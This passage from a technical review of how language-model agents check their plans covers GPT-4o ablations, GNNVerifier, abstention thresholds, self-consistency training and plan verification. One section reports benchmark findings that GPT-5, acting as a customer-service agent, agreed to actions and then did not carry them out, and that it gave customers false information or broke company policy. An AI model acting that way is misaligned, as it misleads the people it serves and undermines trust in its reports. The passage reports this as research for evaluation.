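The system was also tested with either the regular check or the diagnosis switched off. These are GPT-4o's success rates:

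| Version | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, harder | Household tasks | Science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct alone | 48.8% | 30.2% | 85.1% | 50.7% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 31.7% | 94.8% | 57.4% |
| Without the regular check | 44.1% | 29.5% | 93.3% | 53.1% |
| Without the diagnosis | 39.3% | 26.6% | 82.8% | 48.3% |

Without the diagnosis, GPT-4o did worse than plain ReAct on all four sets of tasks. The agent could keep pursuing a goal that the model had wrongly judged suitable and possible. Switching off the diagnosis also removed the limit on retries, so the drop isn't only due to the missing explanation of what went wrong.

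The full system still relies on one model's judgement throughout. If the model wrongly calls a goal blocked, the agent wastes time on an unnecessary prerequisite, and if the model wrongly calls a goal irrelevant, the system drops a useful goal. Returning to an earlier goal also doesn't undo any actions. If the person has left the keys on the hook and the door has locked behind them, going back to the goal "get the keys" won't get them inside.

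### Finding the faulty step or link

When the whole-plan verdict is no, the system can respond more easily if it knows where the fault is. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that scores the whole plan, each step and each link between steps. In one example, every step of a plan reads well on its own, but the mistake is in the links, because the plan produces two images, a poster and a chart, and sends each to the tool meant for the other.

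The checker is a graph neural network, a program that passes information along the connections between steps. It is separate from the language model that writes the plans, so its scores aren't the model's own judgement. Hao and colleagues trained it on correct plans that they had damaged by swapping a tool for a similar one, deleting steps or merging several steps into one. Because they knew where the damage was, they could train the network to locate it.

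The system leaves a plan unchanged if its whole-plan score reaches a threshold. If the score is lower, the system marks every step and link whose risk is above its own threshold, and a language model may edit only those. The model can replace the tool in a risky step, insert a step into a risky link, or change nothing. The checker then scores the edited plan, and the system keeps it only if the score has risen.

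Hao and colleagues tested this on four sets of tasks that require a plan for using software tools. The table shows how often GPT-4o's plans exactly matched the reference plan when it wrote each plan in one go:

| Version | AI models | Multimedia | Daily services | UltraTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 34.2% | 49.6% | 72.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o revises it without a diagnosis | 31.2% | 48.4% | 48.2% | 30.8% |
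| GPT-4o revises it with the checker's scores | 43.8% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 42.8% |

Revision without a diagnosis made the plans less accurate in all twelve combinations of four sets and three ways of writing the plans. The measure may exaggerate the harm, because it counts a different but valid plan as wrong. Even so, a developer whose forward-backward check finds a contradiction shouldn't simply ask the model to try again.

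A poor diagnosis can also make plans worse. When Hao and colleagues replaced the graph network with a simpler one that ignored the connections between steps, accuracy fell below that of the original plans in five of six comparisons. In the worst case it dropped from 41% to 33%.

The system edits a plan only when the whole-plan score is low and at least one step or link is above its risk threshold. If the whole-plan score is low but no step or link is above its threshold, the language model has nothing it may edit, and the plan stays as it is. This omission is important because a forward-backward check is meant to catch plans whose parts look fine when the whole doesn't. A risky step in a plan with a high overall score doesn't trigger an edit either.

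### Declining to act

If there is no good reason to trust either judgement, a system can hold off on acting and look for more information. InferAct, for example, alerts a person. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) uses a numerical threshold to decide when to hold off, for a model that plans how to restore a computer network after an attack.

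At each point, the model proposes $N$ possible next actions and predicts how much longer the recovery will take after each one. The system then measures how closely these predictions $T^i$ agree with their average $\overline{T}$:

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(T^i-\overline{T}\right)^2\right)$$

The result is 1 if all the predictions are the same and falls towards 0 as they spread out, at a rate set by the constant $\beta$. If $\lambda$ is at or below a threshold $\gamma$, the system abstains. Otherwise it picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery.

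Hammar and colleagues measured recovery time in actions and used three candidates, with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both set to 0.9. If the model predicts five, five and six further actions, $\lambda$ is about 0.82 and the system abstains. With whole-number predictions, these settings let the system act only when all three predictions are the same. No candidate then has a shorter predicted recovery than the others, so the rule picks one at random.

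After abstaining, the system gets feedback from outside the model, for example from a security expert or a simulated copy of the network. The model uses this feedback to propose new actions, and the cycle repeats until the predictions agree.

The threshold can be set to limit the share of hallucinated actions that get through, which Hammar and colleagues define as actions that don't shorten the expected recovery. They collected 100 cases in which the system would have picked such an action and computed $\lambda$ for each. To guarantee that at most 5% of these bad choices get through in future, the threshold must be at least the 96th smallest of the 100 values. The guarantee assumes that the cases are independent and that future bad choices come from the same distribution.

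This limits how many bad actions get through, but the share of bad actions among those taken also depends on how many good ones get through. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 proposed actions are bad and 10 of them get through. If 400 good actions also get through, about 2% of the actions taken are bad. If the rule is so strict that only 40 good ones do, the share is 20%, even though the guarantee is the same.

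The repeated attempts weaken it further, because each new proposal is another chance for a bad action to pass. The feedback also changes what the model proposes, so later proposals may not resemble the 100 cases used to set the threshold.

In tests on 25 recorded incidents, abstaining reduced the rate of hallucinated actions from 6% to 2%. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests (1.13) were unnecessary. That may be acceptable for network security but would be irritating in a shopping assistant.

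Hammar and colleagues note that the guarantee doesn't depend on how the system measures consistency, so a developer could adapt it to a forward-backward check. The developer would collect plans known to be invalid, measure how well the step scores and the verdict agree on each, and set the threshold so that few of these plans pass. This requires a person or an external validator to establish that the plans are invalid. If the step scores and the verdict agree on most of the invalid plans, the threshold will have to be so strict that few valid plans pass either.

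### Fine-tuning on answers that agree

Researchers have also tried to make contradictions rarer. In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave the name *generator-validator consistency* to agreement between a model's answer to a question (as generator) and its own judgement of that answer (as validator).

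Li and colleagues randomly asked the model for either a correct or an incorrect answer, so that it couldn't score well by approving everything. Let $r$ be 1 if the prompt asks for a correct answer and −1 if it asks for an incorrect one, and let $v$ be 1 if the validator's response is "True" and −1 if it is "False". The model's answer and the validator's response are consistent if $r = v$. A validator that always answers "True" scores about 50%. For some tasks, they instead had the validator choose between two options in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time across five tasks.

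To improve consistency, researchers had Alpaca-30B, an early open model, answer questions and judge its own answers. They trained the model on the pairs where answer and judgement agreed, then repeated the process with the improved model. This required no answer key, and it can work because agreement is some evidence of correctness. On general-knowledge questions, answers that agreed with the model's judgement scored 10% higher than the others.

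The table shows the average results on six tasks. It also shows one task separately, in which the model has to change exactly one number on the left of an equation to reach a new total. For example, to turn 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 into an equation that equals 52, the model can replace the 4 with a 1.

| Training | Agreement, six tasks | Generator score, six tasks | Agreement, equation task | Correct answers, equation task |
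|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 64% | 71% | 44% |
| One round | 86% | 76% | 82% | 63% |
| Two rounds | 93% | 77% | 97% | 63% |
| Three rounds | 94% | 74% | 97% | 48% |

The first round improved both agreement and the answers. Later rounds raised agreement further, but the answers didn't keep improving, and on the equation task most of the earlier gain disappeared. Li and colleagues write that the later rounds maintained performance, which is not true of that task.

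One possible reason is that the validator's question covered only whether the new equation was correct, not whether just one number had changed. A model could change two numbers, get the right total and pass its own check. Training on agreement would then reinforce the mistake. A whole-plan question that leaves out part of the goal could have the same effect.

Training can also raise agreement by making one of the two judgements worse. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a small model so that its validator ranked answers in the same order as its generator. On a task of finding synonyms that fit a sentence, the correlation between the two rose from 0.58 to 0.77, but the generator's accuracy fell from 78% to 51% because correct synonyms dropped out of its 100 most likely answers. On a task of naming the category an object belongs to, the correlation rose from 0.76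 to 0.94, but the validator became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Some disagreement between the two is also reasonable. Asked for an example of a noble gas, a model is far more likely to write "helium" than "oganesson", but a good validator accepts both. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, warn that training which ignores this may suppress correct answers. They correct for it by also asking the model for an incorrect answer, and comparing the two probabilities of an answer $y$:

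$$s(y) = \log P(y \mid \text{asked for a correct answer}) - \log P(y \mid \text{asked for an incorrect answer})$$

In a made-up example, the model writes "oganesson" with probability 0.002 when asked for a noble gas and 0.0001 when asked for something that isn't one. For "oxygen" the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.2. The raw probability ranks oxygen higher, but the ratio of the first probability to the second is 20 for oganesson and 0.05 for oxygen, so the corrected score ranks oganesson higher.

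Training with this correction made the generator better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, by up to 7.3 percentage points over the best earlier method, without making the validator worse. The training also used some answers labelled correct or incorrect, so greater agreement wasn't the only cause of the improvement.

### Rewarding steps that other solutions support

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) used agreement to train a model on individual steps. The paper studied mistakes that a model makes during a long solution but not when asked about the same fact separately. For example, one model listed the proper divisors of 220 correctly but added them up to 304 instead of 284. Such mistakes made up nearly 70% of the errors in the two small models studied.

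Their method, SSC-GRPO, has the model write eight solutions to each problem. The usual approach gives every step in a solution the same credit, based mainly on whether the final answer is correct. SSC-GRPO also has the model compare each step with the other seven solutions. A solution that supports the step counts as +1, one that contradicts it as −1, and one that does neither as 0. The step's score is a weighted sum:

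$$r_k = \sum_{j} \alpha_j\, c_{k,j}, \qquad c_{k,j} \in \{+1, 0, -1\}$$

The weight $\alpha_j$ is 0.8 if solution $j$ has a correct final answer and 0.2 if it doesn't. If three correct solutions support a step, one correct solution and two incorrect ones contradict it, and the last is neutral, the step's score is 3 × 0.8 − 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.2. Steps with above-average scores get up to 20% more credit in a successful solution and up to 20% less blame in a failed one.

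These comparisons are only as reliable as the model's judgement. Using GPT-4.1's labels as the reference, Hu and colleagues found that the basic version of a 4-billion-parameter model judged 74.76% of 210 pairs correctly, while the version trained to follow instructions judged 84.62% of 553 pairs correctly. The two versions were right 95% and 97% of the time, respectively, when they reported support, but only 71% and 76% of the time when they reported a contradiction.

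The small adjustments to credit limit the harm from such mistakes. Compared with ordinary training, average scores on seven benchmarks rose from 43.8% to 47.3% for the basic model and from 64.3% to 66.0% for the other. Each training step took over 40% longer. The method uses correct final answers both as a reward and as a reason to trust some solutions more than others, so here too the gain doesn't come from agreement alone.

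### Whether the warning survives

Training a model to agree with itself can undermine a forward-backward check even if the model becomes more accurate. If training removes more contradictions than errors, a larger share of the errors will pass without a warning.

Li and colleagues' results on general-knowledge questions suggest how large this effect could be. Before training, 33.7% of the answers were wrong, and the generator and validator disagreed 20.1% of the time. After three rounds of training, 32.5% of the answers were still wrong, but disagreement had fallen to 3.6%. If the error and disagreement rates describe the same questions and every disagreement involved a wrong answer, checking for disagreement could have caught at most 60% of the errors before training and 11% afterwards. The true shares are probably lower, since some disagreements involve correct answers.

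The share of steps that contradicted other solutions also fell during SSC-GRPO training. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was making fewer mistakes, and its better benchmark scores support that. But contradictions would also become rarer if the eight solutions grew more alike, including in their mistakes.

A developer can test whether training has weakened the check by measuring, before and after training, the share of known invalid plans that trigger a contradiction. If that share has fallen sharply, one option is to use a copy of the model from before the training for the whole-plan verdict. The copy hasn't been trained to agree with the new model, though it may still make many of the same mistakes.

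## Errors that a whole-plan question exposes

A model can approve every action in a plan that fails. Five kinds of fault get past step scores easily, especially if the step question is only whether an action makes sense. For the person who wants to be outside with the keys, they look like this:

| Fault | Example | Situation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Unlock door, leave | The door is still locked, because the person never took the keys |
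| Wrong order | Unlock door, get keys, leave | The door is still locked, although the person now has the keys |
| Wrong target | Get keys, unlock door, let the cat out | The cat is outside and the person isn't |
| Stopping short | Get keys, unlock door | The person is still in the hall |
| Unsupported conclusion | Get keys, unlock door, hang up keys, leave, then "you are outside with the keys" | The keys are on the hook |

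A judge can catch some of these errors if asked a more careful question about each step. Sun and colleagues include "goal misalignment" and "premature conclusion" among the errors that a judge should look for in a single next step. A conclusion is premature if necessary steps are still missing, so the judge has to know what the goal requires and which steps the plan already includes, which is nearly the same as judging the whole plan.

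### Faults in household plans

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) describes a system that checks a robot's plan for position errors, missing prerequisites and redundant actions before the robot carries it out. In the paper's example, a robot making tea checks a timer, heats the water and gets a cup ready. It then pours the tea, sweetens and stirs it, pours it again and serves it. Each action is normal in a kitchen, but the robot never puts any tea in the cup, and it pours twice. The corrected plan adds a tea bag before the hot water and removes the repeated pouring.

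Asking whether this plan ends with a cup of tea should expose the missing tea bag. It may not expose the second pouring, which could waste effort without ruining the drink. To find redundant actions, the developer has to ask about them separately.

In VerifyLLM, a language model first translates the task into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. For a short version of the tea task, the formula is:

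$$F(\text{heat water}) \wedge F(\text{add tea}) \wedge F(\text{serve})$$

$F$ means "at some point", so the formula requires all three actions but not in any particular order. Serving an empty cup and heating the water afterwards would satisfy it. The model therefore has to find ordering mistakes by its own judgement. It goes through the plan one action at a time, sees a few actions on either side, and decides whether to keep, move or remove the action, or insert a missing one.

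The model never judges the plan as a whole, and a larger window didn't always help. The system's F1 score rose from 0.58 with a window size of 3 to 0.65 with 5, then fell to 0.54 with 7. Grigorev and colleagues suspect that the largest window brought in too much irrelevant detail.

They also measured how the system changed household plans written by a small Llama model. With Claude as the checker, order errors fell from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan, but missing actions hardly changed, from 10.3 to 10.2. With the small Llama model as the checker, missing actions rose to 11.2. These counts are differences from a reference plan, so they include valid alternatives, and one extra action at the start can make every later action count as misplaced. Still, prompting the model to look for missing prerequisites doesn't guarantee that it will find them.

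Checking each link between neighbouring steps has limits too. In one comparison by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o corrected any link where a tool's output was a type the next tool couldn't accept. This raised the accuracy of the plans it wrote in one go from 36.8% to 42.4% on UltraTool, but only from 34.2% to 34.8% on tasks with AI models, and not at all on daily services. The plan that mixes up the poster and the chart would pass this check, because both are images.

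### Sound steps that don't add up

Question answering makes it easier to measure how often sound steps fail to support the final answer, because people can compare each statement with a document. In an example from *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B was asked which film's director was born first, "Please Give" or "Moonstruck". The model correctly wrote that Norman Jewison directed "Moonstruck" and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed "Please Give" and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was therefore born first. It then answered "Please Give".

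Chu and colleagues define three properties that a response can have or lack. *Local soundness*, $L$, is 1 if the supplied evidence and the earlier steps support every step of substance. *Alignment*, $A$, is 1 if the steps pursue what the question requests. *Closure*, $C$, is 1 if the claims in the steps, taken as true, establish the answer that the model submits. A response is *globally sufficient* if it has both alignment and closure:

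$$G = A \times C$$

A response has a *local-global gap* if $L = 1$ and $G = 0$. The film answer has one because its steps are sound and aligned but don't establish "Please Give" as the answer.

The study began with 1,300 questions from three standard benchmarks. Two screeners and an adjudicator kept the 866 questions whose supplied documents supported exactly one answer, which also had to match the benchmark's answer. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B each answered these questions once, giving 2,598 responses. Two people independently labelled each response, judging the steps and the alignment before seeing the submitted answer. Another person settled the labels for the 32% of responses where the two disagreed or the labels were inconsistent with each other.

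| | Globally sufficient | Globally insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Every step sound | 1,914 | 145 |
| At least one unsound step | 371 | 168 |

Of the 313 insufficient responses, 145 (46.3%) were sound at every step, so even a perfect step checker would have passed them. Step checks were still informative, since about 31% of the responses with an unsound step were insufficient, compared with 7% of the others.

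In 69 of the 145 gap cases, the steps established the right answer but the model submitted a different one, as it did with the films. Chu and colleagues call this *answer decoupling*. In 51 cases, the steps pursued the wrong target (*path deviation*), and in 25 they stopped before establishing the right answer (*incomplete reasoning*). All but 13 of the 145 ended in a wrong answer.

### Which checkers notice

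Chu and colleagues tested whether automatic checkers could find these cases. Three of the checkers, RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore, compare the claims in a response with the evidence. The other two work without the evidence. The alignment judge, a language model, reads the question and the steps and assesses whether the steps pursue the right target. The closure judge, a model trained to recognise when one text implies another, estimates whether the steps imply the submitted answer.

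Each checker's threshold let it flag at most 5% of the 1,914 reliable responses, those with sound steps and a sufficient whole. The table shows the share of each kind of failure that the checkers caught:

| Failure | Best evidence checker | Alignment judge | Closure judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gap cases (145) | 11.0% | 42.1% | 42.8% |
| Path deviation (51) | 11.8% | 66.7% | 13.7% |
| Incomplete reasoning (25) | 20.0% | 60.0% | 64.0% |
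| Answer decoupling (69) | 10.1% | 17.4% | 56.5% |
| At least one unsound step (539) | 40.8% | 51.8% | 13.7% |

The evidence checkers missed most gap cases because the claims they checked had nothing wrong with them. The alignment and closure judges did much better, but each still missed more than half. The two judges caught different cases, and the figures for the three kinds of gap imply that using both would catch between 61% and 81% of gap cases. Using both would also flag more reliable responses, possibly 10% of them.

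Even with one judge, false alarms can outnumber the gap cases caught. The alignment judge caught only 61, while flagging 5% of the reliable responses means up to 95 false alarms. The checkers all came from different model families than the models that wrote the answers, so a model that judges its own plan may do worse.

### Training the links between steps and answer

Chu and colleagues also propose a training method, *E-Closure*, which teaches a model to change its output when the input it depends on changes. In their example, a novel's author was born in Paris, France, and the task is to name the country. If an altered document gives her birthplace as Berlin, Germany, the model should write a different step. If the steps lead to Germany, the answer should be Germany. If the task is to name the city instead, the steps should lead to Paris.

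Let $z$ be the output that fits the original input $u$, and let $\tilde z$ be the output that fits the altered input $\tilde u$. The function $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. Alongside ordinary training on correct examples, E-Closure pushes both of these differences above 0.5:

$$\ell(z \mid u) - \ell(\tilde z \mid u) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell(\tilde z \mid \tilde u) - \ell(z \mid \tilde u)$$

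A model that always preferred "France" could satisfy the first condition but not the second. The method applies both conditions to the links from evidence to step, from question to steps, and from steps to answer.

E-Closure raised accuracy from about 80% to 92.8% and the share of reliable responses from about 70% to 89.0%, averaged over the three models and three benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. With E-Closure, gap cases made up 6.2% of all responses, compared with 10.4–11.6% for the other fine-tuning methods and 5.4% for the untuned models.

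E-Closure avoided most of the increase in gap cases that other training caused, but it didn't reduce them below the starting level. Insufficient responses of all kinds fell from about 13% to 8.5%, so the share that were gap cases rose from roughly 41% to 73%. Most of the failures that disappeared had an unsound step. A step checker would therefore miss a larger share of the remaining failures, and a question about the whole plan would matter more.

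### How far this carries over to action plans

The study covers question answering by fairly small models that were given all the necessary evidence and didn't use a thinking mode. Alignment applies to plans with little change, since a sequence of sensible actions can lead to the wrong goal just as a sequence of true statements can answer the wrong question.

Answer decoupling applies less well to plans. In question answering, the model submits an answer separately from its steps, so the two can differ, but in a plan the actions are the output. Excluding the 87 insufficient responses that involved decoupling, 18 of which also had an unsound step, leaves 226. Of those, 76 were sound at every step, or about a third, compared with nearly half when the decoupling cases are included.

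However, some agents make separate claims about their actions. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested models as customer service agents and found that GPT-5 repeatedly agreed to an action after the user confirmed it, then failed to carry it out. A judge that reads only the agent's final reply can't detect this.

In a plan, an action can also undo an earlier one, as hanging up the keys does. These questions mostly avoid that problem because facts such as Jewison's year of birth stay the same whatever the model writes next. This could make the gap larger for plans than for questions. The 46.3% is good evidence that approving every step isn't enough, but it can't be used as an estimate for plans.

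### Right outcomes from wrong steps

The opposite mismatch was more common in the study by Chu and colleagues. In 371 responses, the steps addressed the question and would have established the submitted answer if they had been true, but at least one step was unsound. Of these responses, 199 had a wrong answer and 172 had the right one.

The 199 wrong answers show why the wording of a whole-plan question matters. A closure judge takes the steps as true, so it can pass a conclusion that rests on a false premise. For example, the keys may be on the hook when a plan reads "with the keys already in your pocket, unlock the door and leave". The plan's wording still implies that the person gets out with the keys. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the model the starting situation and the actions without the plan's commentary.

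The 172 right answers show that a good outcome doesn't mean the steps were sound. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found the same pattern when models compared two replies, chose the better one and explained why. Among the correct choices, the explanation was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to make such comparisons. In one example about the French Revolution, a model chose the right reply because of its structure and called both replies factually correct, although the rejected one contained historical errors.

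These figures may be somewhat too high, because an explanation counted as flawed if it differed too much from a human reviewer's. But Wang and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the pattern, which is that a guess between two options is often right. Suppose a model has a sound reason for its choice in a share $k$ of cases and guesses in the rest. The share of its correct choices that come from guessing is then:

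$$\frac{(1-k)/2}{k + (1-k)/2} = \frac{1-k}{1+k}$$

A share of 26% gives $k \approx 0.59$ and an accuracy of about 79%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82% on comparisons from the same dataset. On maths problems, where a guess is rarely right, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

A yes-or-no verdict on a plan has only two possible answers, so a model can easily get it right for the wrong reason. An open question such as "Where are the keys at the end?" is harder to guess, and a wrong answer reveals more about the model's mistake.

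Agents can also complete a task in the wrong way. Cao and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. About 27% of GPT-5's successes, and up to 78% of Mistral Large 3's, involved a violation such as breaking company policy or giving the customer false information. When successes with violations no longer counted, GPT-5's success rate in the shop fell from 79% to 58%.

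GPT-5 judged these tests, but a manual review of 131 such airline cases confirmed about 94–95% of them for each model. Many of the violations were false statements to the customer, so the actions were wrong less often than the percentages suggest. Still, all these successes would pass a question about the final state, which is a reason to keep the step scores.

### Judging a step with the later steps in view

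Step scores can also take account of the rest of the plan. Whether hanging up the keys is a mistake depends on what the person does next, so the actions up to that point aren't enough to judge it.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, trained a model to judge each step of a solution with the later steps in view. To judge step $i$, the model receives:

$$X_i = (Q,\ H_i,\ s_i,\ F_i)$$

$Q$ is the question, $H_i$ contains the earlier steps and the model's verdicts on them, $s_i$ is the current step and $F_i$ contains the later steps. The model analyzes in writing whether the current step fits the earlier ones, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it serves the goal and whether it is valid in itself. The analysis ends with "correct" or "incorrect", and this verdict becomes part of the input for checking the next step.

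Zhang and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter version with and without the later steps. Without them, its score fell from 72.3 to 56.3 on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error in a maths solution, but only from 72.9 to 71.6 on PRMBench, where the task is to find all the errors. In a separate analysis, the model placed the first error at the wrong step in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and 15.7% with them. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to detours that look like mistakes until a later step uses them.

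Other results make the advantage look smaller. GenPRM, a 7-billion-parameter judge that doesn't see the later steps, scored 74.3 on ProcessBench, the same as the 4-billion-parameter GPRM did after further training. A model trained to expect the later steps may also do unusually badly without them. On PRMBench, though, GPRM beat GenPRM by 73.9 to 67.4.

Zhang and colleagues had trained their models on maths, but the method also worked to some extent on actions. The small GPRM found the earliest critical error in an agent's attempt 47% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter version 54%, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1 when asked directly.

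Including the later steps of a finished plan takes little extra processing because those steps already exist. It increased the amount of text processed by 9.6% when the model diagnosed complete solutions. When the model helped to choose steps during a search, the increase was 71.7%, since each candidate first had to be extended to a complete solution.

In a forward-backward check, showing the model the later actions during the forward move may improve the step scores, but it also brings part of the whole-plan judgement into that move. A developer who wants to keep the two judgements separate should hide the later actions until the backward move.

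## How often the whole-plan verdict is itself wrong

When every step score is yes, a forward-backward check depends entirely on the whole-plan verdict. Measured rates of false acceptance (passing an invalid plan) and false rejection (failing a valid one) range from near 0% to near 100%, depending on the model, the problem and the prompt.

### What a correct verdict requires

To judge a plan correctly, the model has to work out the state after every action, confirm that each action is possible in the state before it, and test the goal in the last state. For the plan with the detour to the hook, the states are:

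| After | Person | Keys | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Inside | On the hook | Locked |
| Get keys | Inside | In hand | Locked |
| Unlock door | Inside | In hand | Unlocked |
| Hang up keys | Inside | On the hook | Unlocked |
| Leave | Outside | On the hook | Unlocked |

Only the last row matters for the goal, but each row depends on the one above it. If the model overlooks that the keys went back on the hook, the mistake carries through to the last row and causes a false acceptance.

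Small error rates add up over a long plan. A model that updates the state correctly for 99% of actions and never recovers from a mistake has the right state after 30 actions only 74% of the time.

Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-BabyBench*, measured this kind of tracking in a grid of rooms described in text. The model gets a starting position and a list of moves, and has to give the final position and the direction the agent is facing. The table shows how often four of the seven models in the benchmark's latest version were right on a single attempt:

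| Model | 1–3 actions | 11–15 actions | 16–25 actions | 26 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 96% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 94% | 65% | 40% | 5% |

Writing a plan was much harder than checking one. When the solution took more than 30 actions, Kimi-K2.5 found a working plan 36% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 22% of the time. Malek and colleagues conclude that the strongest models simulate the grid well enough to check a plan they are given.

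That may overstate how reliable the verdicts are, because the model was asked only for the agent's position and direction, which are much less to track than the contents of a kitchen. If nothing blocks the agent's way, the model can also compute the answer from the moves without using the map. On levels with a locked door, where the map matters more, Kimi-K2.5 was still right 96% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 90%.

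### When a transformer can learn to check plans

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* examines whether a transformer trained on short plans can learn to check longer ones. The answer depends on whether counting additions and deletions is enough to show if a fact is true now. The paper identifies two kinds of problem for which it is:

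- In a *delete-free* problem, no action makes anything false. A fact is true if it was true at the start or if any earlier action added it.
- In a *well-formed* problem, every action really changes each fact listed in its effects. A fact then has to alternate between true and false, so its starting value plus the additions minus the deletions is always 1 or 0.

The locked-door problem is well-formed because the person can only unlock a locked door and can only hang up keys they are holding. Suppose the actions were instead "make sure the door is locked" and "make sure the door is unlocked", which are possible whatever state the door is in. If the door starts locked and the person does the first action twice and then the second once, the count for "locked" is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, although the door is now unlocked. The door's final state depends only on which action came last, and that can't be determined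 from the counts.

Actions with *conditional effects*, which depend on the current state, can be even harder. For example, pressing a push-button switch turns a lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. To work out whether the lamp is lit, the model has to track whether the number of presses was odd or even.

The proof has four steps:

1. A transformer can count because its *attention* mechanism, which combines information from earlier tokens, can give all of them equal weight. A small formal language called C-RASP describes tasks that a program can solve by counting earlier tokens and comparing the counts.
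2. Earlier work had shown that if a task has a C-RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones, provided that training works in a certain idealised way.
3. That result assumes a fixed vocabulary, but longer plans often involve more objects. The paper therefore adds an operation that tests whether two object names match, whatever the names are, and proves that the guarantee still holds.
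4. Delete-free and well-formed problems have such programs. Some other planning problems provably don't, because checking them requires finding the last relevant action or telling odd from even.

The paper tests these predictions on small transformers with the same design as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The training plans had 11 to 100 actions and the test plans had 101 to 200. Each invalid plan either missed the goal or contained an impossible action.

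The transformers stayed accurate on longer plans for the well-formed and delete-free problems, such as one about a robot that carries balls between rooms. Their accuracy fell as plans got longer on a version of a problem about putting coloured balls in bags where an action could add a colour that was already there. They did no better than chance on Lights Out, a puzzle where pressing a light switches it and its neighbours.

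Lights Out became learnable when it was rewritten with a separate action for every on/off combination of the lights a press affects. A corner light has two neighbours, so pressing it becomes 2³ = 8 actions. This makes the puzzle well-formed, and the transformers then judged even the longest plans perfectly. For a developer, this suggests including what each action changes in its description, such as "unlock the locked door", though nobody has tested whether this helps a large language model.

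The theory doesn't cover models that write out their reasoning before the verdict. A model that writes down the state after each action, as in the table of the locked door, can fill in each new row from just the previous row and the next action, so it doesn't have to recover everything from counts.

### GPT-4 as the judge of its own answers

GPT-4 did badly in an early test of self-judgement. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, gave it four sets of 100 problems. One set used the Game of 24, where the task is to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. Another used graph colouring, where the task is to colour a network's points so that no two linked points have the same colour. The other two used Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with disguised names.

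GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a separate prompt had it judge that answer. If it found a fault, its criticism went into the next prompt along with all the earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, Stechly and colleagues replaced GPT-4's judgement with an external validator that reported the first error. They also tried a version without criticism, in which GPT-4 simply answered the original question up to 25 times until the validator accepted an answer. The table shows the share of problems solved:

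| Problem | Single answer | GPT-4 as judge | Validator, with criticism | Validator, no criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

Self-judgement made the results worse on three of the four sets. The validator improved results on all four, and on three of them GPT-4 did better with more attempts and no criticism. Much of the benefit therefore came from recognising a correct answer when one appeared, which is what a whole-plan verdict requires.

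GPT-4's error rates show why its own verdicts didn't have the same effect. The last column is the share of wrong answers that it rejected minus the share of right answers that it rejected:

| Problem | False acceptance | False rejection | Difference in rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 69 points |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | −2 points |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 66 points |
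| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 2 points |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected almost every answer, correct or not. It passed over correct answers and usually ended with a worse one. A judge that rejected everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero, so GPT-4's low rate doesn't show that it judges well.

A judge can have high accuracy and still do little or no better than one that rejects every answer. GPT-4's verdicts on Mystery Blocksworld were 79.6% accurate, but 397 of the 500 answers it judged were wrong, so rejecting every answer would have been 79.4% accurate. In graph colouring, GPT-4's verdicts were 72.4% accurate, while rejecting every answer would have been 76.4% accurate. The Blocksworld figures are less certain because the two error rates imply an accuracy of 82%, but the reported accuracy is 72%.

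GPT-4 sometimes gave the wrong verdict after calculating correctly. When Stechly and colleagues showed it expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but called only 79.1% correct.

### Writing down the state after every action

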